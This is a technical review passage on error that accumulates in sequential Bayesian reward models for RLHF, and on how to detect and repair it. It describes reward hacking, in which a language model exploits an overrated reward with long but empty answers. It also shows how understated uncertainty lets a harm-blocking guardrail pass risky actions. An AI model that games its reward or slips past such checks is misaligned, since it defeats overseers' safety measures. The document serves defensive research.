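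Some Bayesian reward models have no sequence of posteriors. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, fit a variational posterior to one preference dataset, with a penalty for departing from a fixed prior. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes a model whose weights stay fixed after training and whose predictions adapt to example comparisons in the prompt. The confidence this model outputs depends on a training setting, λ. At the theoretical optimum, 16 examples count as 16 observations of a new pair if λ is 1 and as 160 if λ is 0.1. The paper's experiments include both values.

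| Work | Passed to the next update | Data used in each update | Updates in the longest run | Calibration measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | Gaussian over 200 directions | Newest comparison | 60 | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Network parameters | Newest 64 choices | Up to 3,125 | No |
| Cercola, Capretti and Formentin | No posterior | All comparisons, for the curvature | About 17 | No |
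| *RewardUQ* | Nothing | Whole dataset, once | 1 | Yes |

### A Kalman filter updated on each comparison

Zhou and Biyik provide the clearest case of a posterior that one update hands to the next. Their method, Preference EKF, works as follows:

1. Train the network by gradient descent on eight labelled comparisons, save its parameters along the way, and extract the 200 main directions in which they moved.
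2. Start with a Gaussian over those directions, with a variance of 0.07 in each.
3. Add 0.0001 to every variance before each new comparison, as if the parameters had drifted slightly.
4. Request the comparison with the largest expected information gain, then update the mean and covariance from that label alone.

In step 4, the filter repeats its straight-line approximation five times per label, each time at the improved estimate.

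The main tests used 12 simulated control tasks, in which the system compared short stretches of robot movement. A program generated the labels, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. The four competing methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network), a Laplace approximation of the whole network, and Markov chain sampling of the last layer. All four were retrained on every comparison collected so far.

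Over 60 comparisons, the filter predicted held-out choices significantly better than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace. Its lead over last-layer sampling was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Last-layer sampling took 780 minutes and the filter took 12. Last-layer sampling carries no approximate posterior forward, so the small difference suggests that accumulated error did little harm to the filter's predictions. But the two methods treat different parameters as uncertain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of updating in sequence.

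The calibration evidence is more limited. The filter's advantage in expected calibration error comes from one task, a simulated walker, with three random seeds. Diagrams that pool all the tasks and seeds also appear to favour the filter and last-layer sampling, though Zhou and Biyik judge them by eye. With labels from real people, none of the methods predicted choices well, and selecting comparisons actively was no better than selecting them at random. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, which a single Gaussian cannot represent.

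Sixty comparisons are also too few to test accumulation. Each comparison informs only one direction, so at least 140 of the 200 directions received no data. Their variance rose from 0.07 to 0.076 only because of the noise added in step 3.

That added noise would matter more over a long run of comparisons. In a direction where every comparison carries one unit of information, the variance would stop falling at about 0.01. Old errors would then fade, as they do in models of changing preferences, but the filter would remain too uncertain about preferences that never change.

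The filter's treatment of labels could instead make its stated uncertainty too small. It models each label as a measurement with a noise variance of 0.07, chosen to allow for mistaken labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label's variance is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5, so the filter gives such a comparison at least 3.6 times the weight it should have. If most comparisons were of this kind and the data outweighed the prior, the stated standard deviation would be roughly half its correct size. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all three noise settings, so a developer who tuned them to improve predictions could not assume that the resulting standard deviation was correct.

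### Calibration after a single fit

*RewardUQ* reports broader calibration measurements, but each of its models was trained only once, on one dataset. It compared ensembles of small heads, ensembles of low-rank adapters, dropout and a Bayesian linear head, on datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. Its calibration errors are low partly because the researchers, when choosing hyperparameters, first rejected settings whose expected calibration error exceeded 0.05 or whose error in the probability limits exceeded 0.01 on validation data. They then tested the chosen settings on a separate benchmark, where smaller models' firm forecasts were still slightly overconfident.

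The linear head in *RewardUQ* includes a shortcut designed for repeated updating. The Laplace weight of each comparison, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), changes with the estimated reward gap d. *RewardUQ* follows Das and colleagues (2025) in dropping these weights so that the system needs to add each comparison to the precision matrix only once. The matrix then does not depend on the order of the data or on outdated estimates.

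This shortcut makes the posterior too narrow from the start because it gives every comparison a weight of 1, although the correct weight never exceeds 0.25. Once the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviation is at most half the Laplace value, and for comparisons with a reward gap of 3 it is about a fifth. A developer can widen the intervals by a constant, but no single constant is right for both easy and difficult comparisons. *RewardUQ* did not test whether the shortcut stays calibrated over many updates.

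The Laplace-based work updates its reward model repeatedly but reports only accuracy. After seven updates, using 1,400 comparisons in total, its best setting predicted 59.7% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 56.1% for ordinary RLHF, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9% in a single run. Both tests used a 70-million-parameter language model, and a larger reward model replaced human judges. The paper calls its uncertainty estimates calibrated but includes no measure of calibration.

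### Thousands of updates without a calibration test

Asghari and colleagues appear to have published the longest run of a reward model learning from comparisons. Their 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64, allow up to 3,125 updates. PEARL made more updates, but it learned from ratings and passed repeatedly through the same few thousand interactions. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at one million choices, which would take about 15,600 updates.

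Asghari and colleagues report that the win rates of earlier online RLHF algorithms collapsed after some number of batches. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal that the language model receives. The remedy leaves the reward model's update rule unchanged, so the collapse is weak evidence of accumulated error in the reward model. Their language model trains on a single reward estimate from a separate head, without a penalty for uncertainty, so a spread that was too narrow could affect which choices the system requested but could not directly weaken a safeguard.

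### How a narrow posterior shapes the next batch

In one example, the system must label the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. Before training, the ensemble disagrees most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral", so the system asks people to choose between those. The ensemble disagrees least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. As people make more choices, the ensemble becomes confident about some pairs and the system stops asking about those pairs, even if that confidence is misplaced.

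In the model with length and detail, the exact posterior after ten batches has a precision of 20 for the sum of the two weights and 2 for their contrast. Suppose the system can now request comparisons that each add one unit of precision to either the sum or the contrast. Using the exact posterior, it would request the next 18 about the contrast, bringing both precisions to 20. The mean-field posterior has a precision of 11 for both, so a system using it might divide the 18 comparisons evenly. Even an exact posterior computed from all the resulting data would then have a precision of only 11 for the contrast, rather than 20.

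The same error changes the language model's output. Hahami and colleagues start from the standard result that RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), up to a normalising constant. Suppose that 1% of a language model's answers are long but empty, and that the reward model overrates them by 0.5. All other answers have a known reward of 0. Let β be 0.1, as in the earlier example of the penalty for uncertainty. The correct penalty of one unit reduces the share of empty answers to 0.007%. Halving the stated standard deviation cuts the penalty to a quarter of a unit, and the share of empty answers rises to 11%.

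At first, this exploitation creates an opportunity to correct the reward model. When 11% of answers are long but empty, about 20% of randomly chosen pairs contain exactly one such answer, which people can reject. If further training makes 99% of the answers long and empty, the share of such pairs falls back to 2%. Choosing pairs by uncertainty can prevent this correction even earlier. When 11% of answers are empty, 84% of prompts will have at least one among sixteen candidates, but if every member of the ensemble gives these answers the same inflated reward, the system will tend to request a different pair.

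When corrective comparisons do arrive, a posterior that is too narrow shifts slowly in response. After a hundred batches in the length and detail example, halving the weight of the old estimate would take 11 comparisons with the exact posterior and about 84 with the mean-field posterior, if each comparison is worth one unit of information about the contrast.

These steps form a loop in which understated uncertainty can prevent its own correction. Random comparisons, or a fixed share of answers from the original language model, could help avoid this by continuing to supply evidence from outside the loop. No published study appears to have measured the whole loop in a reward model with an inherited posterior, so its strength in practice is unknown.

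### What a confidence bound inherits

A safety rule might use an answer only if a lower confidence bound on its reward is above some threshold. For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and standard deviation s, a 95% lower bound is μ − 1.645s. If the estimate is unbiased but its typical error is k times s, the true reward falls below the bound with probability

1 − Φ(1.645/k),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For k = 2, this is 21% instead of 5%.

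Stricter rules lose more of their protection. The table gives the actual failure rates for three nominal rates. It includes results for k = 6.6, the ratio of error to stated standard deviation reached in the length and detail example after a hundred updates.

| Nominal failure rate | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 29% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 15% | 32% |
| 0.0001% | 0.9% | 6% | 24% |

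If the standard deviation is half as large as it should be, a rule designed to fail once in a million cases fails almost once in a hundred. Developers who want a very small risk therefore depend most on an accurate standard deviation.

These rates apply to an answer picked without regard to its estimated reward. A system that searches for high scores tends to find answers whose rewards it has overestimated. Suppose ten answers have the same true reward, their estimates have independent errors, and the system uses the answer with the highest estimate. The 95% lower bound for that answer then exceeds its true reward 40% of the time even with the correct standard deviation, and 90% of the time if k = 2. An exact posterior that took into account that the ten rewards are equal would avoid this problem by pooling the estimates.

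Hahami and colleagues point out that their penalty helps only if the variance tracks the true epistemic uncertainty. Developers often tune the strength of the penalty by hand, which may hide poor calibration. If they use the strength that the theory prescribes, nothing compensates for a variance that is too small.

### Guarantees from a Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that would block an AI system's action if the action's risk of harm might be too high. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world, each of which predicts the probability of harm for any action. Averaging these predictions is not cautious enough, because the correct theory might have a low posterior probability. Relying on the theory that predicts the highest probability of harm would be safe but would give far-fetched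 theories too much influence.

They compromise by weighting each theory's prediction by its plausibility. For an action x and data D, the guardrail finds the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | D) · P(harm | x, τ, D)

and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate of the risk. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory. The proof requires a countable set of theories that make distinct predictions, and the true theory must be among them with a prior probability above zero. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough.

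It also assumes the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues write that the bounds can in principle be estimated with enough computing power to approximate the posterior. They list imperfect estimation among the open problems.

An inherited error could defeat the guardrail. Suppose one theory gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm and another gives it 50%, and the exact posterior favours the low-risk theory by 19 to 1. The weighted predictions are 0.0095 and 0.025, so the guardrail uses the high-risk theory and estimates the risk at 50%. If past updates have made the odds wrong by a factor of ten, the posterior favours the low-risk theory by 190 to 1. The weighted predictions become 0.0099 and 0.0026, so the guardrail uses the low-risk theory and estimates the risk at 1%. If the high-risk theory is true, the guardrail lets through an action that causes harm half the time.

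More data will correct a single error of this size, but may not correct one that recurs. With exact updating, each observation raises the log odds in favour of the true theory by, on average, the KL divergence between the two theories' predictions. Suppose people prefer one kind of answer 75% of the time, and a rival theory predicts 70%. A batch of 64 comparisons then adds 0.39 to the log odds on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A step error that cuts the true theory's odds by a third at every update would cancel this evidence, and a larger recurring error would make the posterior converge on the wrong theory.

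Deployed reward models rarely receive independent data, since they are often used to choose their own comparisons. Even with such data, exact updating ensures with probability at least 1 − δ that the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. A guardrail could therefore use the highest harm prediction among all theories whose posterior probability is above that limit. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and δ is 0.05, the limit is 0.05%.

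With an approximate posterior, the limit must be lower to allow for accumulated error. If each update could reduce the true theory's odds by a factor of up to 1.01, the limit would have to be about 21,000 times lower after a thousand updates. The guardrail would then have to include every theory with a posterior probability above roughly two in a hundred million, and it would probably block almost everything.

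## Detecting and repairing accumulated error

To detect accumulated error, a developer has to compare the stored posterior with something that does not depend on it, such as fresh labels, the old data, or a simulation with known rewards. The training metrics from each update come from the approximation itself and can look the same whether or not the posterior is accurate.

### Figures that stay normal

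Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) explain in *Yes, but Did It Work?* that a good value of the variational objective does not mean a good fit, because the objective differs from the KL divergence to the posterior by an unknown constant. In sequential updating, even knowing the constant would not reveal the error from earlier updates, because each update targets the product of the previous approximation and the new likelihood, which already contains that error. In the example of length and detail, the KL divergence between the mean-field solution and its target is only 0.00004 at the hundredth update, and these divergences add up to 0.27 over all hundred updates. By then, the divergence between the stored posterior and the exact one averages about 2.8.

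The KL divergence between successive posteriors is equally uninformative. At the hundredth update it averages 0.0098 for the mean-field posterior and 0.0096 for the exact one, so both seem to settle at about the same rate. The posterior's width doesn't help either, because it is what needs checking.

Yao and colleagues propose a better diagnostic, k̂. The developer draws parameters from the approximation, divides the target density by the approximate density at each draw, and fits a curve to the largest ratios. A heavy tail gives a large k̂. The approximation is close if k̂ is below 0.5 and unreliable if it is above 0.7. In the example, the value that k̂ estimates is 0.009 if the target is the one used in the latest update, and 0.89 if the target is the exact posterior on all the data. The diagnostic therefore detects the accumulated error only if the developer kept the old comparisons. *Validated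 Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) also gives a case in which k̂ is low but the approximation is poor. *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) proposes starting short sampling runs from the approximation and measuring how far the means and covariances move, which gives lower bounds on their errors. These runs also need the old data.

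### Scoring each batch before training on it

A developer can check the model's calibration without extra labels by recording its forecasts for each new batch before updating on it, then comparing them with the batch's labels. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) gives a method for doing this after every batch without raising the risk of a false alarm. The developer starts with one unit of hypothetical capital and bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply. If the forecasts are calibrated, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

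*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses such bets to monitor the calibration slope of mortgage models, the factor by which the log odds should be multiplied to match the outcomes. An update that triples every reward gap lowers the slope from 1 to 1/3. A bet on that slope would reach 20 after about 11 comparisons if each had a forecast of 0.95 and a true probability of 0.73. Xu also found that a constant slope could reproduce 78% of the month-to-month variance in one model's ranking performance. Swings in a reward model's accuracy may likewise be weak evidence about its calibration.

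*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that simply multiplying the bets no longer gives a valid test when labels arrive late and the system makes further forecasts before the outcome of an earlier one is known. One of the paper's repairs greatly reduces statistical power. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) suggests tracking calibration over time, because biases in different weather conditions may cancel when pooled.

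Errors in directions that ordinary batches hardly inform take many batches to detect. After a hundred mean-field updates, the estimated contrast between length and detail is typically off by 0.65, but an estimate from a single batch has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Detecting an error of that size with 80% probability by averaging the signed errors over later batches would take roughly 200 batches.

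### Refits and simulated streams

Periodically refitting on all stored comparisons gives the batch approximation, and its difference from the running posterior is the error added by updating sequentially. Both the means and the widths need comparing, because in the example the widths are identical after a hundred updates, but the estimates of the contrast typically differ by 5.8 times the reported standard deviation. The shared width is also too small, which only near-exact inference or a simulation would reveal.

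A simulated stream provides known rewards:

1. Draw reward parameters from the original prior.
2. Simulate labels in batches of the same size as the real ones. If the system normally chooses its own comparisons, let it do so here.
3. Run every update with the code used in deployment.
4. Check whether the final intervals contain the parameters from step 1, then repeat with new ones.

Twenty streams, or 2,000 updates, would be enough for the length and detail example, because about 5 of the 20 intervals for the contrast would contain the true value instead of 19. The simulated people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the test isolates approximation error and cannot detect drift or a wrong model.

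Averaging over the prior can hide failures that occur in only one region of parameter space, or errors with opposite signs in two regions. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws the parameters from the current posterior, simulates further data and fits the real and simulated data together. Skipping the old data and continuing from the stored posterior would treat the accumulated error as the truth. In the example, another hundred simulated updates from the stored posterior would show 85% coverage, when the actual coverage after 200 updates is 18%. Fitting the real and simulated data together would show 61%.

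The errors a check can detect also depend on which quantities it compares. Modrák (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, points out that earlier checks of this type could never detect a posterior that equals the prior. Comparing the likelihood of the data under the true and fitted parameters can detect this error.

### How many audit labels are enough

When a reward model selects its own comparisons, testing it on those comparisons can give a biased estimate of its error. The developer can avoid this with an audit set, by picking pairs at random, collecting labels and scoring the model's predictions before training on those pairs. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) gives a pass-or-fail test that counts how many outcomes fall outside the model's prediction sets and compares the count with a binomial distribution.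 A one-sided version of the test rejects only overconfidence.

Suppose the sets should contain 95% of outcomes but actually contain 85%. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants at least an 80% chance of detecting the problem, 52 independent labels are enough, with an alarm raised when six or more outcomes fall outside their sets. Reducing the false-alarm risk to 1% and raising the chance of detection to at least 95% takes 134 labels, with an alarm at 14 or more misses. The same numbers apply to comparisons in which the model gives the favoured answer a 0.95 probability of winning, where a miss is a loss by that answer.

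These figures are for one audit of one group. Ten audits at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Testing ten groups of answers at once, with each test at 0.5% to compensate, takes 97 labels per group. Valentin also recommends tolerating small deviations, because a test with a very large sample will reject any real model. But if 90% coverage is acceptable, distinguishing it from 85% takes about 250 labels instead of 52.

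Checking the intervals for preference probabilities takes far more labels, because one label is not enough to measure a probability. Measuring a probability near 0.65 to within five percentage points takes about 350 labels on the same pair, so checking 52 such intervals would take about 18,000. Scoring joint forecasts of several labels needs fewer labels, and these forecasts depend on the model's uncertainty about those probabilities. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), most Bayesian methods did about as well as a plain network on single predictions. The methods differed clearly on joint predictions of ten labels, but ensembles and dropout still did no better than the plain network.

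### Probes for rarely compared directions

Suppose that when the model forecasts 0.95, it is right 95% of the time on 99% of pairs and 60% of the time on the other 1%. Its overall accuracy on these forecasts is 94.65%. The developer would need about 25,000 labels to detect the error by auditing random pairs, but only seven if they knew which pairs to test.

Valentin suggests sorting cases by predicted uncertainty and testing each group separately. This finds models that are overconfident where their predicted uncertainty is lowest. It wouldn't separate the two directions in the example, because the mean-field posterior gives both the same variance, so the grouping has to come from the data.

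One way to choose probes for a reward head on frozen features is to add up the outer products of the feature differences in all past comparisons. With 512 features, this matrix has about 262,000 entries, and the developer can update it without keeping any text. A second matrix describes pairs of answers from the current language model. People have rarely judged the directions with a lot of variation in the second matrix and little in the first, and training may exploit them. The probes are pairs that differ mainly in such a direction, for example answers with equal detail and very different lengths. If each probe carries one unit of information about the contrast, 18 probes would expose the typical error as reliably as the 200 ordinary batches above.

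Neither matrix includes anything the features omit, so the audit should also contain pairs written by people and the highest-scoring answers from large candidate sets. For joint forecasts, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) draws random pairs of inputs and tests the predictions on them together, which remains practical with many features. Probe results don't measure average coverage, so a developer should report them separately from the random audit.

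### Repairs compared

The table applies four repairs to the mean-field posterior for length and detail, after 100 batches.

| Repair | Old data needed | Error ÷ stated standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.6 | 23% |
| Core set of ten batches, added last | A tenth | 6.6 | 23% |
| Refit whenever the number of batches doubles | All | 3.5 | 42% |
| Revisit every batch's factor until all settle | All | 3.0 | 48% |
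| Store one shared direction as well as the diagonal | None | 1.0 | 95% |

Nguyen and colleagues' method uses the core set of old examples only just before prediction. A core set of 200 images per task raised average accuracy on ten scrambled-digit tasks from 90% to 93%, and 5,000 images per task raised it to 95.5%. Networks trained on the core sets alone did poorly on these tasks, so the inherited posterior was useful, which it was not in Farquhar and Gal's harder digit test.

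The core set has almost no effect in the example because it comes too late. The stored posterior has a precision of 91 along the contrast, and ten batches add one unit, so the estimate moves only about 1% of the way toward them. Fitting those ten batches alone from the original prior would give a typical error of 0.71, hardly worse than 0.65, and would reduce the ratio of error to stated standard deviation to 2.3. However, it would give a less accurate estimate of the sum of the weights, on which ordinary answers depend. Replay therefore repairs a posterior best when the old data enter the main fit, as in temporal-difference VCL, or replace the inherited prior.

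Periodic refitting removes the inherited error at each refit. Refitting after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 batches processes 127 batches in total, compared with 5,050 for refitting at each of 100 updates. Error builds up again between refits, but in the example the ratio never exceeds about 4.2, however long the deployment. The factor of three that remains after a refit comes from the mean-field family. Covariance inflation could widen the intervals to compensate, but it would not correct the estimate.

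### Revisiting old factors

Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, stores a separate approximate factor for each batch. The product of the prior and all the factors is the approximate posterior. To revise one factor, the algorithm divides it out of the posterior, multiplies the remainder by that batch's actual likelihood, and projects the result onto the approximating family. Dividing this projection by the remainder gives the new factor. The algorithm sweeps through the batches until the factors stop changing, so later data can improve earlier approximations. For example, the curvature of an early comparison no longer stays fixed at a value calculated from an outdated reward gap.

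In the Gaussian example, the sweeps recover the exact mean, but the variances remain too small because every factor omits the correlation. Each sweep takes as much computation as one pass through all the data. For a 512-parameter head with a full covariance matrix, each factor contains about 132,000 numbers, so storing the factors for a hundred batches takes about 50 megabytes. For a network with seven billion parameters, even a diagonal factor contains 14 billion numbers per batch. Nguyen and colleagues note that their core-set method is a limited form of such message passing, in which the core set's factors come last.

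### Rebuilding the prior in function space

In *Continual Multi-Task Gaussian Processes*, Moreno-Muñoz, Artés-Rodríguez and Álvarez (2019) set out to show that repeated approximation need not accumulate error. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and their method stores a joint Gaussian over the function's values at a few chosen inputs, including the correlations between those values. Before each update, the method picks new inputs, predicts the function's values there from the old posterior, and uses that prediction as the prior. The number of chosen inputs can grow with the data.

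The longest test made 1,000 updates on a record of sunspot counts, with one observation each. It started with 10 stored inputs and added one for every 100 observations. The final curve still fits the whole record, but the only evidence is a set of plots, with no coverage figures or comparison with a full refit. In a shorter test with ten batches, the prediction loss on the first batch rose only from 0.131 initially to 0.132 after the second batch and 0.133 after the tenth. However, each batch covered a new stretch of the input, so later data would be expected to have little effect on predictions for the first. In another test, where every batch covered the same range, predictions improved, but the number of stored inputs also grew.

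The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of stored inputs. About twenty inputs are enough for a curve over time, but a reward function of 512 features would need many more. Any detail that the new inputs don't capture is permanently lost.

### Storing the correlations

The last row of the table uses a different approximating family. The exact precision matrix in the example is a multiple of the identity plus a term in the one direction where both weights rise together. Storing that direction removes all of the error and requires no old data. Real posteriors have more than one such direction, but the step errors still stop adding up if the family can represent the structure that recurs in every batch.

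A full covariance matrix for a 512-parameter head takes about a megabyte. For larger networks, Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, develops Kalman-type filters that keep a subspace of the parameters, a subspace and the last layer, or a low-rank covariance matrix. He compares them on clothing images by the accuracy of forecasts made before each update, which does not test the width of the posterior. For a network of seven billion parameters, storing ten directions takes 70 billion numbers, about ten times the size of the network. These filters still leave error in the directions they drop, and a last-layer posterior leaves error in the features.

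### When to keep the data

For most reward models, the simplest repair is to keep the comparisons and refit the model on all of them. The datasets in *RewardUQ* have at most 273,000 comparisons each. Even a million comparisons, stored as differences in 512 features, fit in about two gigabytes, and one step of an exact logistic-regression fit takes about 2.6 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a server can do in seconds. There is little reason to pass an approximate posterior from month to month when refitting takes so little computation.

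Training the whole network takes more compute, because the old features change. If 200,000 comparisons have two answers of 1,000 tokens each, one pass through a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 12 hours on a modern data-centre GPU. A developer can do that every month but not after every 64 choices. Sequential updates make sense between refits, and for systems that must learn within seconds of each answer, like Zhou and Biyik's robots. Regular refits keep the sequence short and let developers measure the error that has built up.

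Privacy is the main exception. Farquhar and Gal give the example of a hospital that may not want to keep patient data indefinitely, and people's choices between chatbot answers can also reveal their health or politics. If all comparisons must be deleted after 30 days, only a posterior can preserve their information beyond that. The developer should then store the correlations, run simulated streams before deployment, and ask some users for permission to keep a few hundred audit labels.

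A right to have one's data erased on request, such as the one in EU data protection law, is easier to honor if the developer has kept the data, because the developer can then delete that person's comparisons and refit. A sequential posterior has already absorbed the comparisons and any step errors they caused, and they can't be removed from the posterior alone. Storing one factor per user would allow approximate removal by division, but the other users' factors would still reflect the deleted one until the algorithm revisited them, which requires those users' data.
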